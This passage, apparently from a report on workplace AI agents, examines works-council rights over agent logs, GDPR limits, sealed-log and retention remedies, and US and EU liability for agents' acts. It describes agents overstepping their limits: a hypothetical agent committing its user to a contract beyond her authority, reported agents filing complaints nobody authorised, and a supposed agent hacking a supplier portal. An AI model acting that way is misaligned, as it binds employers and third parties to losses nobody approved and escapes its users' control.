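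The council can also consult an outside expert on the technology. The Act treats this as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the employer can't refuse on the grounds that the council already knows enough. Gehrmann and colleagues note that the two sides still have to agree on who the expert is and what the advice will cost.

Employers have long argued that the rule is too broad. Bitkom (2023) asked for codetermination to apply only when an employer actually uses data to monitor staff. This is a reasonable request, because almost all office software keeps some record of its users, and a company may have to negotiate over a tool that nobody would ever use for surveillance. But an employer with no plans to monitor staff can later change its mind and use the same software to do so. A manager who has just quarrelled with Jana could open last month's log, and Jana might never find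 out.

For now the broad reading stands, and employers' groups accept it as the law. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, says the rule covers any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible. That reading may not last. Covington reported in July 2026 that Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work, and that employers' associations and trade unions are due to propose changes.

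### ChatGPT through private accounts in Hamburg

The main exception so far comes from a case about a chat assistant. A company published guidelines allowing its staff to use generative AI at work. Anyone who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open a private account at their own expense and access it through a web browser. The group works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim injunction requiring the company to block ChatGPT.

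The court refused on 16 January 2024. *Germany*, an article by Schulke and Papke, the two lawyers who obtained the decision, sets out the court's reasons. The company had not installed ChatGPT on its equipment, did not provide accounts and could not monitor private ones. Browser records showed who had used ChatGPT, but the company and the council already had an agreement about browsers.

The court also rejected the council's other arguments. It held that the guidelines governed how people do their work, which is not subject to codetermination, and that there was no concrete risk to health. It added that the council still had a right to be informed and consulted about AI, but that a breach of that right would not justify an injunction.

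Almost all the facts that decided the case are different for Jana. Her company provides the account, and its administrators can read at least some of what the agent records about her. Her agent also acts in the mail and order systems, which keep their own records. Schulke and Papke expect a different result where an employer provides company accounts. There appears to be no published German ruling on an agent like Jana's, but a court wouldn't need a new principle to decide such a case, because existing case law covers central logs of what named employees do.

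The case is less clear if the company buys the agent but leaves detailed recording off. Gehrmann and colleagues explain the Hamburg exception by the employer's lack of access to employees' data. Here, an administrator could gain that access by switching recording on, which takes a minute. Since the test is whether the system is suitable for monitoring, the council has the better argument. An employer could strengthen its position by having the vendor disable the feature permanently, but it would then have few records for investigating an incident.

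A private agent connected to the work mailbox with the company's permission falls somewhere in between. The council would have no say over the agent's own history under the Hamburg court's reasoning, because the employer can't see it. The mail server would still record each message under Jana's name. Like the browser records in Hamburg, those entries may already fall under an agreement between the company and the council, but that agreement was probably written when Jana herself wrote every message sent from her account.

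The ruling therefore gives employers an incentive to have staff use private accounts, which avoids negotiating with the works council but leaves the employer with the least evidence when something goes wrong. Avoiding negotiation would be a poor reason to choose private agents. The decision came from a court of first instance in interim proceedings, and according to Keßenich, in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, it concerned voluntary use. A company that required its staff to use an agent would have less reason to rely on the ruling.

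### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Data protection law applies whether or not a company has a works council. Two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most for agent logs. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Under data minimisation, it may process only the data that the purpose requires. If Jana's company keeps a log to reconstruct the agent's mistakes, it can't simply use the same log to rank staff by speed. An employer that used AI for the ranking could also take on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

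The company also needs a legal basis for keeping the log. Germany used to have its own general rule for employee data, but Gehrmann and colleagues report that it conflicts with EU law and no longer applies, citing a Federal Labour Court judgment of May 2025 among others. Employers must now rely on the GDPR directly. Consent is a weak basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse it and can later withdraw it. An employer can instead rely on its legitimate interest in finding out what went wrong, unless the employee's interests outweigh it.

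Even then, the processing has to be necessary. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" strictly, as objectively indispensable. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that processing meets this test only if the employer has no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. This is a strong argument against letting administrators read every conversation. If metadata shows that the agent sent the message at 23:10, the company doesn't need to read Jana's conversations to establish the time. It has a better case for reading the conversation in which she wrote "as discussed". The test is stricter still for information about her physiotherapy, because health data needs a further justification.

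A works agreement, the binding contract between an employer and its works council, can't lower these standards. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must respect the GDPR's minimum protections. In the same month, the Hesse Regional Labour Court held that data protection itself does not fall under the co-determination right in no. 6. A council can't use that right to force a fixed deletion period, so it may have to persuade the employer to agree to one.

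Gehrmann and colleagues also raise the more serious possibility that the rules on electronic communications allow an employer to process emails only as far as needed to transmit them. On this reading, works agreements provide no exception, and violations could carry criminal penalties. If a court applied this reading to agents, a log that copied whole emails could be unlawful even with the works council's full support. A company should get legal advice on this before it records any content.

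Regulators have said little about agents specifically. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a similar version of the GDPR, published its early views on them in January 2026. The office explicitly says the report isn't "guidance", as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out, so employers can't treat it as a set of approved practices.

The ICO's report is still useful because it covers both sides of the conflict between limiting personal information and monitoring agents. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns organisations against defining purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and against giving an agent information just because it might be useful one day. The ICO's summary lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants among the new risks, but it also counts a system with no means of monitoring or stopping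 its activity as poorly implemented. An employer that kept no log because of the privacy risk would therefore have a problem with the ICO over the lack of monitoring.

The ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need other agents to do it. This could protect Jana's privacy if the supervising agent checked her conversations and alerted a person only to a suspected error. It could also make surveillance much easier, since an agent could read thousands of conversations in perhaps an hour, a task that would take a manager months. A works council would have good reason to ask whether it was agreeing to limited error checks or to wider surveillance.

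### What the remedies cost an investigator

The most promising compromise is to let administrators see metadata but keep the content sealed until there is an incident. The system still has to record the content from the start. An investigator could open Jana's conversation but couldn't look for a pattern by browsing her colleagues' conversations to see whether the agent had misunderstood them in the same way. The investigator would also need metadata or a complaint to learn of the incident. Because the employer can still unseal the content, the works council still has a say.

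Requiring two people to open the content makes it harder for a manager to read it out of curiosity. At Jana's company, they could be a security officer and a member of the works council. Access will take longer, especially if the incident happens on a Friday night and one of them is away until Monday. One administrator should therefore be able to stop the agent alone, which doesn't require reading the logs. The company should also tell the council in advance that customer data in the logs is confidential, because the Act's duty of secrecy covers only business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential.

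Short retention protects employees even if the other safeguards fail, because nobody can misuse a deleted log. It also hinders investigators more than any other remedy. At least half of the 59 incidents in Manifold's record took 70 days or more to become public, by which time a 30-day log would have expired. The companies may have known earlier, but a customer who is given the wrong delivery date for a spring order may not complain until spring. A company could keep content for a month and metadata for longer, and stop deleting the relevant entries as soon as anyone reports a problem.

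Jana could also use a private agent for her private life and the company's agent only for work. An investigator would lose almost nothing, because her physiotherapy was never useful evidence. The company's agent would need only the fact that she is busy at three, not the reason. The arrangement fails if she gives her private agent a work task, since the company then has no record of the instruction. She is more likely to do that if she thinks her manager reads everything she types into the company's agent. Heavy logging could therefore leave the company knowing less about what its employees' agents do.

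A works agreement can make these safeguards binding. It applies directly to every employee it covers, and they can waive their rights under it only with the works council's consent, so Jana's manager could not get a valid waiver from her alone. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that the agreement specify the purpose of the processing and who may see which data, and require a record of each access. It should also specify how far the employer may monitor performance, preferably using anonymised data or only when there is a specific reason.

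Under the agreement, an investigator must follow a procedure and sometimes leave a question unanswered. If the agreement allows the log to be used only to reconstruct the agent's errors, the company can't use the log to prove that Jana works slowly. The agreement would also restrict measuring how quickly individuals respond to approval prompts, which IMDA suggests doing. The company could still measure this for a whole department without identifying anyone.

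Negotiation can take months. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that if a company and council can't agree at first, they start with a temporary arrangement in which the council tolerates the system while it monitors and audits how the employer uses it. This would suit agents well, because neither side can know beforehand how much private material the logs will contain.

For most office work, the best of these arrangements is to seal the content so that only two people together can open it. This preserves the instruction, which an investigator can't get from metadata, and makes casual surveillance difficult. A small company may have no works council and nobody suitable to be the second person. It could give that role to an outside data protection adviser, or record only metadata and accept that some incidents will remain unexplained.

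### The agent's memory after Jana leaves

When Jana resigns, the company has to decide what to do with her agent's memory. The agent may have stored that one customer accepts deliveries only before noon, that another usually pays late, that Jana has physiotherapy on Tuesdays and that she finds her manager difficult. The company has a good claim to the note about deliveries but hardly any to the notes about her physiotherapy and her manager.

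If the company took the easiest option and gave the whole memory to Jana's successor, the successor's agent would have her customer information from the first day, but the successor could also learn about Jana's health by asking an ordinary question. The agent would also keep acting on remarks that nobody can check with Jana. The ICO warns that one false item in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. If Jana's agent had wrongly stored that a customer pays late, the successor's agent might send that customer stern reminders for years.

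Deleting everything protects Jana but loses the useful notes, and possibly the explanation for a mistake that no one has noticed yet. Employers also shouldn't assume that the vendor will delete a departing employee's data. In its terms, SpaceXSI promises to delete or return data within 30 days of a written instruction after the service ends. That deadline applies when a company stops using Grok Bot altogether, so it doesn't set a date for deleting one departing employee's data.

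It would be better for Jana to go through the memory before her last day, with her successor in mind. She could copy facts about customers into the company's customer database, where colleagues can correct them, and delete the notes about herself. If she leaves suddenly or on bad terms, the two people who can open sealed logs could do this instead. Stored notes are fairly easy to delete one by one, but Gehrmann and colleagues explain that it is hardly possible to remove specific information from a trained model. The employer should therefore check beforehand whether its contract lets the vendor train on employees' conversations.

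If Jana used a private agent, as the Hamburg employees used private ChatGPT accounts, she keeps the agent's memory when she leaves. The company can revoke the agent's access to the mailbox, but it cannot delete what the agent has already stored about the company's customers. It can ask Jana to delete those notes, though it has no way to check that she has.

The employer should check for open complaints about a company agent's work before anyone deletes the agent's memory. The customer who received the impossible delivery date may still want compensation, and Jana's conversation with the agent could be the only record of what she told it to promise. The company should keep that conversation under seal until the dispute is over and delete the rest.

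## Liability and legal duties when an agent acts for an employee

An outsider who loses money because of an agent's message will want compensation, regardless of who the company thinks should have checked the message. Suppose Priya, a purchasing assistant at a food company in Sacramento, may place orders of up to $5,000. She asks her agent to "sort out the boxes before the holidays" and goes home. At 1:15 a.m. the agent emails a packaging supplier from her account, accepting a two-year contract worth $60,000 a year. Only the head of purchasing may approve a contract of that size. By the time he hears about it, the supplier has printed $18,000 worth of boxes with the company's logo.

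### The authority Priya had and the authority she seemed to have

Agency law determines when one person, the agent, can make commitments for another, the principal. In the US, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act that way. Priya has this authority for a $4,000 order but not for this contract, and she can't give her software authority she lacks. Software can apply the same principle by intersecting permissions, as in Lena's case.

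The contract may still bind the company through apparent authority. This exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief comes from something the principal did. If the company had paid without complaint for three earlier $50,000 contracts that Priya arranged, the supplier would have a good case. A new supplier that got its acceptance from a purchasing assistant in the middle of the night would have a weaker one. A claim in the email that Priya could sign wouldn't help the supplier much, because the belief has to come from the company's conduct.

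An employer can therefore protect itself by telling suppliers that it honours large orders only if they include a number issued by the finance department. This notice also protects the employer when an employee exceeds her authority without using software.

The company's reaction can also affect whether it is bound by the contract. If the head of purchasing reads the terms and accepts the first delivery because he needs the boxes, he will probably have ratified the contract, meaning that the company has adopted it after the fact. If he doesn't want the contract, he should tell the supplier at once.

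If the contract doesn't bind the company, the supplier might seek compensation from Priya. Under US law, someone who claims to make a contract for another person implicitly promises that she has the authority to do so. It is unclear whether Priya made that promise, since software wrote the email while she slept. California generally requires employers to reimburse staff for necessary losses they incur doing their jobs, so the company could still end up paying.

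### Why the software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" is misleading here. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and owes the principal loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Software has no money either, so the supplier couldn't collect $18,000 from it.

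A court would therefore ask whose tool the agent was. The acceptance looks more like the company's own act if the company supplied the agent and let it email suppliers. If Priya connected a private agent without permission, the acceptance looks more like her act, and the supplier has to rely on her apparent authority.

Air Canada made a related argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few of them are likely to accept the airline's argument.

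Different rules apply when the agent causes harm without making a contract, for example by sending one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer itself wasn't careless. The software isn't an employee, so the injured supplier would normally have to show that a person was careless, such as Priya giving the agent far too much access or an administrator ignoring a warning. Breaking an internal rule doesn't necessarily take Priya's conduct outside the scope of her work, so a company that bans private agents could still be liable for the way she used one in her job.

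### Contracts that no person read

Nobody at Priya's company read the supplier's terms before the agent accepted them, but that alone doesn't invalidate the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form contracts even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it.

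These laws do not settle who has authority to bind a company. E-SIGN's protection applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which a party can prove in any manner, including with evidence of the security procedure used. The supplier could use the login records to connect the email to Priya's account, but it would still have to show that Priya had, or appeared to have, authority to bind the company.

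UETA was written with software that follows preset instructions in mind, such as a system that reorders stock when supplies run low. Its official comments also discuss programs that might learn and act autonomously, and they invite courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. Unlike a reordering system, which buys what its owner programmed it to buy, Priya's agent chose a two-year commitment that nobody had mentioned.

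UETA gives the company little help with mistakes. It sometimes lets an individual undo a transaction after making an error while dealing with someone else's software, if the software offered no chance to correct the error. Here the software was acting for the company, so the company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the other party should have noticed the error. If the agent had ordered 1.4 million boxes for a firm that normally buys 14,000, the supplier should have noticed. A two-year contract at a normal price would not alert the supplier to a mistake.

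### California's bar on blaming the AI

As Vogel notes, California prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, so it can cover a vendor, an employer and perhaps an employee in the same case.

AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create automatic liability. Suppose Priya's agent sent the confidential prices to a competitor, and the supplier sues for negligence. The supplier still has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss. The company can't defend itself by saying that the AI decided to send the file, but it can argue that it took reasonable precautions, that nobody could have foreseen the disclosure, or that the competitor already had the prices. It can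 also present evidence that the vendor was partly at fault.

AB 316 matters less to the box contract, because a party that breaks a binding contract is usually liable whether or not it was careless. If Priya had neither actual nor apparent authority, AB 316 doesn't give her either.

### When the EU treats a workplace assistant as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but mostly doesn't decide who compensates whom. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. That classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so an assistant that books meetings and writes to suppliers isn't high-risk merely because an employee uses it at work. The Act's high-risk list covers AI meant for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, or making decisions about promotion, dismissal and other terms of employment. It also covers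 AI meant for monitoring and evaluating workers, or for allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

A listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, such as one that only performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting applications into folders by date might qualify, but ranking applicants by their work history wouldn't, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

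An employer can therefore change an assistant's legal status by using it for a new purpose. If a manager tells a general assistant to score salespeople based on their emails, the employer may become the system's provider under the Act and take on the heavier duties that normally fall on the company that made it. A vendor's statement that its product is "not high-risk" protects the employer only while the employer uses the product as the vendor intended.

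Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an employer that deploys such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor the system. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer would struggle to show compliance if its overseer were a clerk who approved 50 prompts a day at a glance and had no power to pause the agent.

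Baum and colleagues point out that the models of oversight behind Article 14 come from systems where a person can intervene at identifiable points. A personal agent may take hundreds of small steps that each look harmless. A stop button meets part of the requirement but helps little if nobody can tell when to press it.

An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty covers workers who are subject to the system, so it would apply to sales staff scored by an assistant that only their manager uses. German law may separately require a works council's agreement.

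None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery. Data protection and employment law apply in the meantime.

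### The losses that EU product liability leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that appears likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control.

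Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes and any data they use professionally. If a defective agent on Priya's phone erased her family photographs, she might recover the cost of restoring them. Her employer couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of restoring its customer database.

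The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if Priya worked in Lyon instead of Sacramento, neither her employer nor the supplier could use it to recover the cost of the boxes. They would need a claim under a contract or national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025. The terms of the vendor's contract will therefore matter more than the new directive for most mistakes a workplace agent makes.

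### Personal agents inside bank accounts

Compensation rules don't determine whether the agent was allowed to access an account. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that banks including Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were rushing to contain the risks of this access. Customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, but the banks hadn't agreed, and most require customers to log in themselves.

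In *You don’t want rogue agents*, Hong (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. According to Vogel, David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that people had shared their data willingly and that the visits were "in no way cyberattacks". Both positions are reasonable. A customer can decide who sees her balance, but her consent doesn't commit the bank to accepting software that may move money by mistake.

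Permission to access a system also doesn't authorise everything the agent does there. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions, and one phoned a bank to file a complaint that nobody had authorised. Bank executives told Mills that they often can't tell whether a customer directed an action. Most of the people she quotes are anonymous, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed rogue agents on its platforms. Her report is therefore better evidence of the banks' worries than of how often agents act on their own.

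Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they already let budgeting apps see transactions. Read-only access would suit a bookkeeper who wants her agent to match payments to invoices. It would also limit the damage if the account were her company's, which matters because the US rules that cap a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers don't cover business accounts.

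### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has produced the first federal appeals ruling on how the main US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents that act for a user, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon at the user's request. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them.

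Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent, the Assistant, out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the district judge did not consider the shoppers' permission sufficient without Amazon's.

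The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on 4 August, largely because of how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, where the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The shopper's browser then sends the request to Amazon, so on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon.

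The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not rule on whether a user's consent overrides the account provider's refusal. It also left tort claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for the shoppers, since Amazon might now bring claims against them.

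Breaching contract terms can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray cites the data company hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but later agreed to a $500,000 judgment after a court found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its case against Perplexity AI, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

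Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint. As of 21 September, the complaint alleged that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The allegation matters because the appeal depended heavily on what the servers did. Amazon could still win the case, because the August ruling only assessed its chances of winning.

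The ruling is also a poor guide to agents that run on a vendor's computers. Muse and Grok Bot can open a website from a hosted machine without going through the user's computer. Cooley warns that these agents carry a greater risk under the CFAA. An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users voluntarily shared their login details. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the company's continued access after a letter telling it to stop counted as unauthorised.

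### When the account belongs to the employer

A bank customer or an Amazon shopper at least holds the account that the agent uses. Priya doesn't hold her work mailbox.

| Account | Who uses the login | Who holds the account | Who runs the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bank account | Customer | Customer | Bank |
| Amazon shopping account | Shopper | Shopper | Amazon |
| Work mailbox | Employee | Employer | Mail provider |

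When Priya clicks "Allow" for a private agent, she consents for herself and may appear to consent for her employer. As with the box contract, whether she can consent for her employer depends on her authority. If company policy forbids private agents, she has no actual authority to connect one. The vendor might still argue that the company, by letting employees approve outside apps, made it look as though she had that authority. An employer that switches off self-service approval weakens this argument and also stops employees from connecting agents this way.

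In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether someone who is allowed to do something in an account may also choose software to do it for her. Letting platforms decide can protect their systems but also shut out useful competitors, while letting users decide puts some of the risk on other people. They favour a middle course in which a platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent meets standards such as clear authorisation, revocability and auditability.

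Their economic model supports this only under its own assumptions, and the simulations don't estimate any real dispute. The proposal also wouldn't give Priya a right to connect an agent to her work mailbox. It protects an account holder's delegation, but the agent can't exceed the user's existing contractual permissions. If her employer has forbidden outside agents, certification alone shouldn't override that.

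Priya doesn't necessarily violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by breaking the policy. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the CFAA merely by using, for an improper purpose, information they are allowed to access. Her employer can discipline her or perhaps sue for breach of contract. Its position against the vendor is less certain, but *Power Ventures* suggests that it could strengthen that position by revoking the agent's access and telling the vendor in writing that it has no permission to return.

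The employer's consent may not be enough to authorize an agent to use another company's system. If the employer approves an agent that signs in to a supplier's ordering portal, and the portal's terms ban automated access, the employer may be breaching its agreement with the supplier. The employer should check those terms before the agent places its first order.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to agents that hack and create both criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

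A bill backed by US senators would set different liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

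The proposal addresses a difficulty in existing law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no person intended it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) likewise reports that existing laws may provide no clear answer. The bill would not help with Priya's boxes, because accepting a bad contract isn't hacking. It might matter if her agent broke into the supplier's portal to find a better price. Her employer's liability would then depend on whether a company that merely uses an agent counts as its operator.

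The bill has not become law, and Vogel still referred to it as a proposal on 31 October. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, which makes quick passage unlikely. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though the senators could reintroduce it.

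Other proposals are broader. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to help third parties sue the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A fiduciary duty would be awkward at work, where an agent may have to choose between the interests of the employee who instructs it and those of the employer who pays for it.

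### Who should bear the loss

The case for making the user pay is that she chose the task and could have set a limit. Priya, unlike the vendor, knew about her $5,000 ceiling. Users who never pay for mistakes may also give careless instructions. But few employees could pay $18,000 for one vague instruction, and an employee who feared such a bill would have a strong reason to hide the mistake. The Ninth Circuit similarly warned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal prosecution for using an AI browser.

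An employer is usually better able to prevent the loss and to pay for it. It benefits from the agent's work, decides what the agent can access, and can buy insurance or tell suppliers which orders to honour. The supplier can't see whether Priya, a colleague or an agent wrote the email. Making the employer pay is harder to justify when the agent was private and the employer had taken serious steps to keep it out, but even then the supplier may be no more to blame than the employer.

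The best argument for vendor liability is that a vendor can fix a fault for everyone at once. Suppose a bug makes an agent accept offers that it should only summarise, and costs each of 2,000 employers $3,000. The total loss is $6 million, and a fix would cost the vendor $200,000. Few employers would sue over $3,000, so without some other pressure the vendor might delay the fix. But a vendor that had to pay for every bad deal would be insuring decisions it knows nothing about, and would probably charge more or stop its agents from sending anything.

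Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If Priya's company paid $3,600 a year for its agents under such a contract, it could recover at most a fifth of the $18,000, even if the software had failed to enforce a correctly set spending limit.

For ordinary business losses, the fairest arrangement is for the employer to compensate the outsider if the employer supplied the agent or made the employee appear to have authority. The employer should then be able to recover the full loss from the vendor if the software exceeded a limit the employer had set. The employee should pay only for deliberate or seriously reckless conduct. In Priya's case, the company would bear the $18,000 loss if it had let her agent send acceptances without a spending limit, but could recover the money from the vendor if it had set a limit and the software exceeded it.
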